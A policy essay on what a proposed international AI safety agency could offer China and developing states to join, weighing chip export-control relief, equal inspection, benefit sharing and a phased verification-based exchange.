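# What an international AI agency could offer China and what it could offer developing states

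## What an AI agency would ask of states and what it could offer

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence, check whether states and their companies comply, and perhaps distribute some of the technology's benefits. No existing body has all these powers. The idea gained prominence in spring 2023, when three cofounders of the AI company OpenAI called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for very powerful AI. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded, and many observers expected several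 overlapping ones.

The UN has since built part of the structure. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025: a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments look for common ground. Both fall well short of inspection. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further and called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have not endorsed such a body. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen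 on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

An agency can do little without members, but joining requires states to give something up, so there is interest in offering them inducements. Inducements, unlike threats, are things of value that existing members offer a state in return for joining or complying.

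### What membership would require

Proposals differ a good deal in how much they ask of states, and agreement is harder to reach on the more intrusive ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would write safety standards, help governments put them into law and possibly monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive form, an agency reviews whether a country's laws meet the standards and sometimes whether the country enforces them, roughly as international bodies for aviation and money laundering do. In the most intrusive form, inspectors look for large data centres and enter them.

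*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most would require members to regulate every model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a set threshold. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread, and the European Union's AI Act already uses the highest to identify models that pose systemic risk. Some proposals add a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build a model, and some add a third above which nobody could.

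Scholefield and her coauthors, for example, recommend a treaty under which AI safety institutes (public bodies that test models) would examine a model during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report their customers' computing use, and authorities would track chip shipments through customs and financial records. Inspectors would visit sites on a routine schedule or when one member challenged another over a suspected breach.

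A stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that draws on its own intelligence services. A shared technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments.

Members would also have to keep dangerous technology away from non-members. Under a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, an international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A member's safety duties would be to adopt domestic AI rules, accept inspection, and not pass dangerous chips or models to outsiders.

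### Why states would hesitate

The largest sacrifice for a state with frontier AI would be capability. A pause order or a ceiling on training compute would keep it from building systems on which military and economic advantage may depend. The loss is tolerable if every state bears it, but Ho and colleagues expect some states to be especially reluctant to join agreements on state AI development because they fear that others will cheat in secret.

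They may also fear for their own secrets. An inspector who can tell whether a data centre is running a forbidden training job may learn a lot about the permitted ones, and that knowledge could reach an adversary. The two fears conflict because inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat exposes more about the states that comply. Ho and his coauthors think automated monitoring of large training runs and strict information security could ease the conflict. They also note that negotiating verification was fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and unsuccessful for the Biological Weapons Convention.

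Membership would also burden a country's firms. Audits and reporting cost money and delay products, and trade restrictions take away customers. A government may mind these burdens less if its companies already face similar rules at home, and more if it is trying to start an industry. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that countries with less advanced AI sectors may evade an agreement, or never join it, if they think membership would hold back their own developers.

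That worry is more reasonable than it looks. A compute ceiling doesn't constrain a country today if nobody there can train a model anywhere near it. But ceilings would have to come down over time, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take 10²³ in four years, and an agency that wanted to keep restricting it would have to lower its ceiling a hundredfold. A poor country that signs early may be giving up a capability it could only have used later.

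### The two audiences

A capable rival is a state that can develop frontier AI itself and is in strategic competition with the state making the offer. In 2026, seen from Washington, this chiefly means China. China has its own AI companies, engineers and data centres, but export controls (rules, mainly American, that require a licence for certain sales) restrict its access to the best American chips and to some of the equipment for making chips. It also cannot reliably see what American laboratories are doing. If it stays out of an agency, it can keep building AI and can publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No one can withdraw these once others have copied them. It can also gather other states around its own institutions, as it did in July 2026 when it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. An agency cannot limit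 the most dangerous AI development if China refuses to join, which is why Scholefield and her coauthors hold that an effective treaty would need both the United States and China.

A developing state is a low- or middle-income country without frontier AI of its own. Dennis and colleagues use the World Bank's income threshold, a gross national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. China also fell below that threshold, but its frontier AI excludes it from the definition. A developing state has a vote in international bodies, a growing market and perhaps land and electricity for data centres. It tends to lack computing power, trained staff and, in many places, dependable internet connections. Outside an agency, it could keep buying AI from any willing seller and using free models. Its absence would hardly affect frontier development at first. But a company that wanted to escape the agency's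 rules might look for a host among non-members, and an agency of rich countries would struggle to be accepted as a world body.

Some countries fit neither description. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted chiefly the United States and China as frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. The offer that would attract a country like these three probably falls somewhere between the two cases.

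### The offers

The agency would own almost nothing that a state wants, because governments and companies hold the chips, the models and most of the money. Any inducement it offered would therefore be a promise by some of its members. The table lists the main possible inducements.

| Offer | What the joining state would get | Who would have to provide it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-control relief | Looser export rules for advanced AI chips or the equipment that makes them | The United States and allies with similar controls | Capable rival |
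| Equal inspection | Verification of comparable foreign facilities on the terms it accepts for its own | The United States and its AI companies | Capable rival |
| A say in standards | Votes or seats where the agency sets thresholds and tests | Existing members, who lose some influence | Both |
| Chips or computing | Hardware for its own data centres, or time on machines elsewhere | Chip-exporting states, chip makers and cloud companies | Developing state |
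| Model access | Use of a model through its owner's servers, which the owner can cut off | AI companies, with their governments' consent | Developing state |
| Money | Grants, or a share of AI profits or tax revenue | Rich states and AI companies | Developing state |
| Training | Skills for engineers, officials and regulators | Governments, universities and companies | Developing state |

Much of the lower half of the table counts as benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's gains by sharing resources, access to systems, or money. Some of this already happens without an agency. Dennis and colleagues mention an American partnership that pledged $100 million for capacity building and AI access in developing countries, and a 2023 Chinese initiative whose principles include shared benefits. At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted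 partners" scheme to give other nations access to advanced American models (News Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

An agency would attach safety duties to the gift. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's similar 2025 plan for a "Grand Bargain" under UN auspices, in which the United States and China would begin talks at once and set up a first version of the agency by 2028.

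The upper half of the table is harder to fill from existing practice. A developing state can take computing time or a grant without threatening the giver. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing with a competitor poses greater political and security problems. They imagine the United States doing it mainly from a position of great dominance, to reassure other states that their basic interests are safe. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Washington and Beijing had not settled their dispute over AI chips and export controls when the two presidents met.

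### Four tests of an offer

The first consideration in any offer is its value to the state receiving it, which can differ widely from the market price. A country without engineers or a steady electricity supply gets little from a shipment of chips. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go much deeper than access, and they doubt whether a body devoted to distributing AI would be an effective way to promote development.

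The giver spends money, but when the recipient is a rival, it mainly loses part of its lead. Sharing may also indirectly add a competitor to the race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology with a lagging state brings it close enough to the front to make racing worthwhile, when it might otherwise have stayed out.

Credibility is the chance that the receiver will get what the giver promised and keep getting it. As Dennis and colleagues warn, a state that has planned its hospitals or ministries around foreign AI is worse off after the service is withdrawn than if it had never had it. Credibility is also a problem for the giver, because the receiver may take the benefit and neglect its duties.

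Proliferation risk is the chance that an offer spreads the dangerous capability the agency exists to contain. It varies with the form of the offer. A model's owner can shut off a user's access if the user turns out to be making weapons, but cannot take back weights it has already shared. This test often conflicts with the credibility test, because a benefit that the giver can withdraw at will is safer to offer but harder for the recipient to rely on.

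### A simple joining condition

A small inequality helps to keep these considerations apart. It is a teaching device and the numbers below are invented; nobody has measured these quantities for any country. A state joins if

**qR + pB + X > C**

where:

- R is the value to the state of the reduction in shared risk, and q, between 0 and 1, is its confidence that the others will comply;
- B is the value of the inducement to the receiver, and p is the chance that the giver delivers it;
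- X is the cost of being left out, for instance if members refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards;
- C is the cost of the safety duties.

R should count only the part of the gain from a safer frontier that depends on this state's joining, because everyone gains from a safer frontier, whether or not they are members. That part is large for a capable rival, because the others are unlikely to hold back unless it does. A developing state would get nearly all of the gain without joining, which is one reason to give it a low R even if its people are just as exposed to the danger.

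| Case | qR | pB | X | Sum | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, first offer | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 10 | 70 | 90 | Stays out |
| Rival, q raised to 0.8 | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 10 | 94 | 90 | Joins |
| Rival, B doubled to 80 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 10 | 90 | 90 | Breaks even |
| Developing state, first offer | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 5 | 17.5 | 12 | Joins |
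| Developing state, p cut to 0.1 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 12 | Stays out |

With these numbers, the rival responds more to assurance than to inducements. Each 0.1 increase in q, its confidence that the others comply, is worth 8 points to it, and it joins once q passes 0.75. Doubling the inducement, which might mean a very large concession on chips, only makes it indifferent to joining. The reverse is true of the developing state. Perfect confidence that everyone else complies would add 2.5 points to its sum, so when delivery is doubtful (p = 0.1), it would only break even, at 12. It needs a p above roughly 0.23.

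The first of these results depends heavily on R. If the rival's government thought the shared danger half as serious, R would be 40. Even with complete trust in inspection, the total would then be 40 + 20 + 10 = 70, and the government would stay out. Equal inspection can raise q, but it would not bring in a government that does not believe in the risk.

The inequality does not fully capture two of the four tests. It omits cost to the giver because it describes only the receiver's choice, so an offer can satisfy it even if no parliament would approve that offer. It reflects proliferation risk only indirectly, through R. An inducement that spreads dangerous capability lowers R for every member, including those who paid for it, and some members may then no longer satisfy the inequality themselves.

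The model leaves out much else. A government may join for prestige, or refuse because it finds foreign inspectors on its soil humiliating. It may also be divided, with a foreign ministry that wants the treaty and an army or AI industry that does not, so a single total for the country would mean little. A state may sign and collect B but quietly skip part of C. The terms also change while states decide, since X grows as more countries join. But Ho and colleagues caution that a club of like-minded founders may find it harder to enlist the rest later.

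Of the things the condition leaves out, bargaining matters most for the rival. The condition treats the offer as final, but a state that would gain on balance by accepting can still refuse in the hope of a better offer. A state has good reason to try this if it knows the agency cannot work without its participation. A developing state can seldom bargain this way alone, but a large group of them might be able to.

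## Whether to offer China relief from chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and officials refuse them by default. Some American analysts think relief from these rules is the best inducement Washington can offer China, others would never offer it, and a third group would keep the subject out of AI safety talks. The possible forms of relief differ a good deal in what they would give China and in how easily Washington could undo them, though analysts often treat relief as a single concession.

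### What relief could consist of

The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traces how the controls grew in layers. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, which now designs China's leading AI chips, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. Rules issued in 2022 blocked sales to China of the A100 and H100, then the best chips of the American company Nvidia. Nvidia designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, and a year later the Commerce Department banned those too. In December 2024 the department tightened limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip's processor with data. Washington could loosen any of these controls separately.

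| Form of relief | What China would gain | What Washington could later take back |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips below a performance line | More computing, mainly for running models | Future sales only |
| Top chips | Faster training of frontier models | Future sales only |
| High-bandwidth memory | A scarce part for Chinese-designed AI chips | Future sales only |
| Chipmaking equipment | The ability to make more and better chips itself | New machines, plus servicing of installed ones |
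| Rented access to chips abroad | Computing time without owning the hardware | Nearly all of it, at once |
| Removal of firms from blacklists | Supplies for particular companies | Future supplies |
| No further tightening | A stable basis for planning | The promise itself |

The performance limit for finished chips can stay fixed or change over time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Biden administration's policy as "freeze-in-place", which keeps the limit fixed while American technology advances. Under a "sliding scale", Washington would permit better chips as Huawei's own improve. In November 2026 the limit was Nvidia's H200, the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead. Rhodium Group warns that sales below the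 limit can still matter, because a chip too weak to train a large model may be good at running one, and China needs a lot of capacity for running models to spread AI through its factories.

Memory and equipment matter more to a government that wants its own chip industry. RANE (2025) noted in August that China was reportedly pressing for easier memory rules in trade talks. Rhodium Group calls the equipment controls "foundational" because they are meant to limit China's own chip production. It contrasts them with "transactional" controls that Washington uses for bargaining, such as the restrictions on chip-design software that the Trump administration imposed in 2025 and soon withdrew. Relief on equipment would also need the consent of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron make some of the most important machines.

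Rented access to chips is the easiest form of relief to reverse, because the chips stay in a data centre outside China and the operator can close the account. But in the week of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

The last form in the table doesn't require handing over any hardware. OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China* reports that in 2025 the bureau in charge of export controls was told to avoid tough moves on China during trade talks. Trump had also traded away controls in 2018, when he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese company ZTE at Xi's personal request, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. In both cases Washington wanted a trade deal and asked for no safety duties in return.

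### What Beijing has asked for

China's requests seem to have changed over two years. At the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *MAD problem*. Two years later, MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that chip controls were notably absent from the Beijing summit, partly because China felt less urgency about relief as its own industry grew.

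New controls still provoke Beijing. In July 2026 it denounced American plans for further restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November restrictions. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said, "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" (China Money Network, 2026, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*).

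Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution in Washington, had expected something similar before the May summit. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Hass, he suggested that Xi might seek a "floor" under American efforts to limit China's AI development and its sales of AI abroad. Competition would continue, but it would not grow into a wider campaign of containment. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai also had modest aims for the summit. They saw its value in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue, and did not expect it to resolve existing differences quickly.

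Beijing also worries that safety talks could become a form of control. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that the talks might be another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

A promise of no further tightening may now attract Beijing more than another batch of licensed chips. The evidence for this is thin, because much of it comes from foreign observers and China, like any buyer, has reason to look less eager than it is. If those observers are right, though, such a promise could be among the forms of relief Beijing would welcome most, even though it would transfer the least technology.

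### Trading relief for safety duties

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has become a prominent advocate of lifting the controls in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. After a visit to China, he argued in a New York Times op-ed, described by The Wire China, that the controls have failed and that the two governments should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. According to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, he proposes that the United States scrap its chip controls and that the two countries jointly keep advanced AI away from rogue states and terrorists. He reasons that Chinese companies have got around the controls by combining older chips and quickly copying American advances, so their models trail by only months.

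*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a more conditional version. Its treaty would restrict AI development only when models came close to posing global threats, as judged by a network of AI safety institutes that included China. Governments would enforce cooperation by regulating computing power on equal terms, replacing the hardware controls that Washington now imposes alone.

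The case for such a trade is that relief from export controls would probably bear more directly on what China wants to build than any other American concession. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by McGuire, who opposes relief, reports that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the greatest single constraint on China's AI.

Advocates can also argue that verified limits would remove part of the reason for the controls. Washington withholds chips partly because it cannot see what happens to them after a sale. For the controls to work, officials would have to check who uses a chip and for what, catch diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls do not enable officials to do any of this. If an agency's inspectors could confirm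 that a chip was at its declared location and was not training a forbidden model, selling that chip would be less dangerous.

However, inspection would address only some of the concerns behind the export controls. A chip that runs a permitted model can still help an army plan operations or help a Chinese company take customers from an American one. Inspection also would not achieve the policy's aim of keeping the United States far ahead. When Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the policy in September 2022, he said the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

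The trade would reduce the United States' lead, which McGuire puts at eight months. It would also use up leverage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, criticised the decision to sell H200s on these grounds, calling it a concession that set a harmful precedent for future negotiations.

If Washington lifted the controls for a deal and the deal collapsed, it would also have to win over the Dutch and Japanese governments again. Both adopted controls in 2023 after much American pressure. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Tokyo was willing to lose the Chinese sales but not to quarrel with Washington. Both countries still resist parts of the regime, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. At home, a president who offered relief would face resistance from Democrats and Republicans. Roll Call's *AI export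 controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on the issue during Xi's visit to Washington in September.

The most serious objection to this position is that China would take the chips and cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, says that China strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to break the rules, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to them. McGuire agrees that China would probably not comply, but he thinks it is extremely sceptical of arms control and has little wish to sign. If the institute is right, China would sign in return for small concessions and its signature would mean little, whereas if McGuire is right, it would demand large concessions because it took the limits seriously.

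Supporters of a trade can reply that Washington need not rely on Chinese goodwill or Chinese courts if it eases the controls in small steps, each only after an inspection. That would limit the loss from any one breach, but it would not recover chips already delivered. It would also work only if inspectors could detect a breach, and McGuire says they could not.

### Keeping the controls

Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". He thinks frontier AI will bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never give up to China. A government that believes this has no reason to offer China relief on any terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly said in May 2026 that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024.

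McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, goes further and argues that tighter controls are the way to get a safety agreement. He wrote before the May 2026 summit that Beijing cares more about falling behind than about terrorists misusing AI, and that it will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He sees three ways to change its mind. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that China keeps its word. Washington could wait for a disaster that frightens both governments, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did before the first US-Soviet agreements of 1963. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls.

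He prefers pressure because China depends so heavily on American computing. By his figures, China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. It makes up some of the difference by buying permitted chips, renting computing power, smuggling chips, and making its own with American equipment. He thinks that if Washington stopped all this, the American lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply because it would expect superior American systems to catch it cheating.

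In the joining condition (qR + pB + X > C), McGuire would leave B, the inducement, at zero and raise R, the value China places on reducing shared risk. This could work, but some of his own evidence counts against it. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. A government that believes this might trust an offer less if it came from a rival far ahead, and might then put all its resources into catching up.

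Congress was moving towards this position in late 2026. Senate and House leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays that this was the first time he had signalled support. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out what the bills contain:

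- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also targets rented access abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including Dutch and Japanese machines, and would give allies 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened it so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

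The sponsors cite security and enforcement. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, says the United States should not send its best chips to its biggest adversary. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, wants to end sales of both chips and equipment, and says that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". One specific complaint is smuggling. At a hearing on the day of Scott's approval, Nvidia's cofounder Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally.

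Huang resigned as chief executive in November over affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, thinks the scandal allowed a bipartisan consensus for tighter controls to return. Public opinion leans the same way, though less heavily than Congress. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a survey in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them.

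If the bills become law, a president will be unable to offer China top chips until about the middle of 2028, and Congress could block individual licences for other advanced chips. The "floor" that Chan expected Xi to seek would be harder still to provide, because a president cannot promise that Congress will pass no further restrictions.

Keeping the controls carries little domestic political risk for American leaders and preserves whatever lead the controls create, but companies and allies bear the expense. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024. China has also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which some American officials say has made Washington reluctant to tighten the controls. And if the United States is never willing to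 trade relief from the controls, it can't use them to get China to accept safety duties.

Critics say that export controls are self-defeating. MacCarthy argues that they only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, because its leaders would rather use weaker chips for a while than depend permanently on the United States. *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China's progress but argues that they only delay its catching up.

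Defenders answer that the controls are meant to delay China, and that because AI changes within months, a delay of a year could cover the period when the most dangerous systems first appear. Rhodium Group also gave them some support in 2025, when it judged that it was too early to call the controls a failure, given the loopholes that had let China stockpile parts. It doubted that partial relief would slow China's move toward self-reliance, the main side effect of the controls, because Chinese companies would keep hedging against the next American crackdown.

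### Leaving the controls out of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) would keep export controls out of talks with China on AI risks. Their July paper for Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, proposes regular meetings at which technical experts from both governments would compare how they test and control dangerous models. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would also exclude Chinese access to American models, and neither side would make its conduct depend on the other's.

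They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country adopts a safety measure because it sees a benefit for itself, whether or not the other does the same. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments negotiated when and how to announce this, but neither made its own restraint conditional on the other's.

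MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls separate from safety talks. They reject a deal in which China would get stronger chips for restricting its openly published models. They also say that Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI, which would confirm the fear that Yuyuan Tantian expressed. People who disagree about the controls can accept this separation. MacCarthy calls the controls a policy of the past and McGuire wants them much tighter, but both would exclude them from the dialogue.

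This approach gives up no chips and requires nothing of allies. It could still reduce the United States' lead a little, because some safety techniques also make a model more useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Washington would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The approach is also easier to defend in domestic politics than a trade, since members of Congress can support the talks and tighter controls at the same time.

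This approach gives up the prospect of binding duties, at least for now. A government can learn a better way to test models and then not use it, and no inspector will find out. McGuire adds that the nuclear statement is a poor template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development, because Beijing is far less likely to accept them.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that binding limits are out of reach anyway, though red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue later, once repeated contact has restored some trust. This is plausible as a first step, but they do not present it as a path to an agency with enforcement powers. They want any wider forum that grows out of the talks to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". Anyone who believes that safety requires inspections would have to find another inducement for China or return to the argument about chips.

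### How a phased exchange could work

Several proposals contain parts of a more cautious trade, in which relief would follow verified conduct. The sequence here combines them for illustration.

1. **Declaration.** Each government lists its large data centres and the AI chips in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners record each chip's location and update the entry at every sale. Washington would compare China's list with its own intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends preparing for this in advance by locating undeclared data centres and smuggling routes. China would have to admit to holding smuggled chips, so the agreement would probably need to protect chips that it declared on time.

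2. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and check that none is training a forbidden model. They would do the same at American sites if the agreement included equal inspection. No relief flows until this stage has produced a clean report.

3. **First tranche of relief.** Washington begins with something small that it can withdraw, such as rented computing abroad or a fixed number of chips below the performance line. Chipmaking equipment would come last, if at all.

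4. **Review.** At a fixed interval, perhaps every six months, the agency decides whether China has complied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a link of this kind: members would export large quantities of top chips only to states that the agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A clean finding releases the next tranche.

5. **Automatic reversal.** Each licence expires unless a clean finding renews it. Relief then ends after a breach without a new vote in Washington or at the agency. The rule would have to protect China too, by suspending its duties if the United States failed to deliver.

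China's incentive to comply is weakest near the end of the sequence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that relief comes in four tranches, each worth 10 points to China, and that a secret breach would gain it 15. If inspectors are certain to catch a breach, cheating after the first tranche would lose China the remaining 30 points, more than it would gain. After the third tranche it would lose only 10, so it would come out ahead by cheating. If the chance of detection is even, the expected loss after the first tranche is 0.5 × 30 = 15, and China is already indifferent between cheating and complying.

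One remedy is to include continuing benefits, such as rented computing or machine servicing, that could be withdrawn at any time. These would work better the more China relied on them, but China might refuse them to avoid that reliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges a related difficulty, that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

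The pending American bills would complicate the exchange from its first tranche. The AI Overwatch Act targets rented access, the easiest benefit to reverse, and would give Congress 30 days to block a tranche of advanced chips that the agency had approved. The exchange would therefore work only if a law authorised the whole schedule in advance.

### Facts that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how long the controls can delay China. McGuire's argument depends on a lead of eighteen months or more, and Mallaby's depends on the gap staying at a few months whatever Washington does. The effect of the controls so far is hard to judge. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could produce in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to more than 700,000, according to Rhodium Group, because outsiders didn't know how many parts it had obtained through front companies. The controls have also always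 had large loopholes, so past results are weak evidence of what complete enforcement would do.

It also matters how Beijing reacts to being behind. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes China would not be having the same discussions if it were ahead. It also cites experts who fear that tighter controls would antagonise China and endanger the dialogue. The two governments agreed to resume talks in May 2026 with the controls in force, so controls do not rule out dialogue. However, talks require little of Beijing, and its willingness to hold them is almost no evidence of whether it would accept inspectors.

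A trade also depends on whether inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. If they cannot, Washington would be easing export controls in return for obligations it could not check, which would leave only the other two positions. If they can, McGuire could no longer claim that any agreement would be impossible to verify, but Sullivan's argument would still hold because he values the lead itself.

MacCarthy and Schonander's approach depends on whether China would take part in safety talks that excluded chips, which is uncertain. China would not do so in 2024. At the May 2026 summit, the two leaders revived the AI dialogue without settling anything about chips. This favours the approach, but the summit took place before the November restrictions.

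## Equal inspection and a say in standards as an offer to China

An offer to China does not have to include chips. As a capable rival, China may care less about what it receives than about knowing that the United States is keeping to the same limits, and about its standing among the states that set those limits. If so, Washington's best offers would be equal inspection, in which each side opens comparable facilities on the same terms, and a share in writing the agency's rules.

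The evidence is stronger for assurance than for standing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think the fear of holding back alone has already weakened regulation in the United States and China. American lobbyists helped turn Congress against strict safety rules by warning that the rules would let China take the lead. The Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. More chips would not remove this fear, because China still could not see what American laboratories were building. Inspection raises q, the term in the joining condition for China's confidence that the others comply.

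Chinese officials do talk about China's standing. When Xi met Trump in November 2026, he described a relationship "grounded in respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September, a foreign ministry spokesman called for a fair system of global AI governance with the UN at its centre, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). After the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, another spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

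These are stock phrases, and Xi used the same formula about drug enforcement and telephone fraud. Wanting respect also doesn't mean wanting inspectors. Nuclear diplomacy may be a better guide to what China wants. For years China refused to join American and Russian arms talks, arguing that the two countries had far larger arsenals and should cut them first. That suggests Beijing wants equal strength as well as equal rules, and inspection can provide only equal rules.

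### How equal inspection would work

The two governments could inspect each other directly or let an agency do it. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. For years, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket factory in Utah while Americans watched one at Votkinsk in Russia. An agency would send staff from many countries, which might be easier for both sides to accept but would let more people near their secrets.

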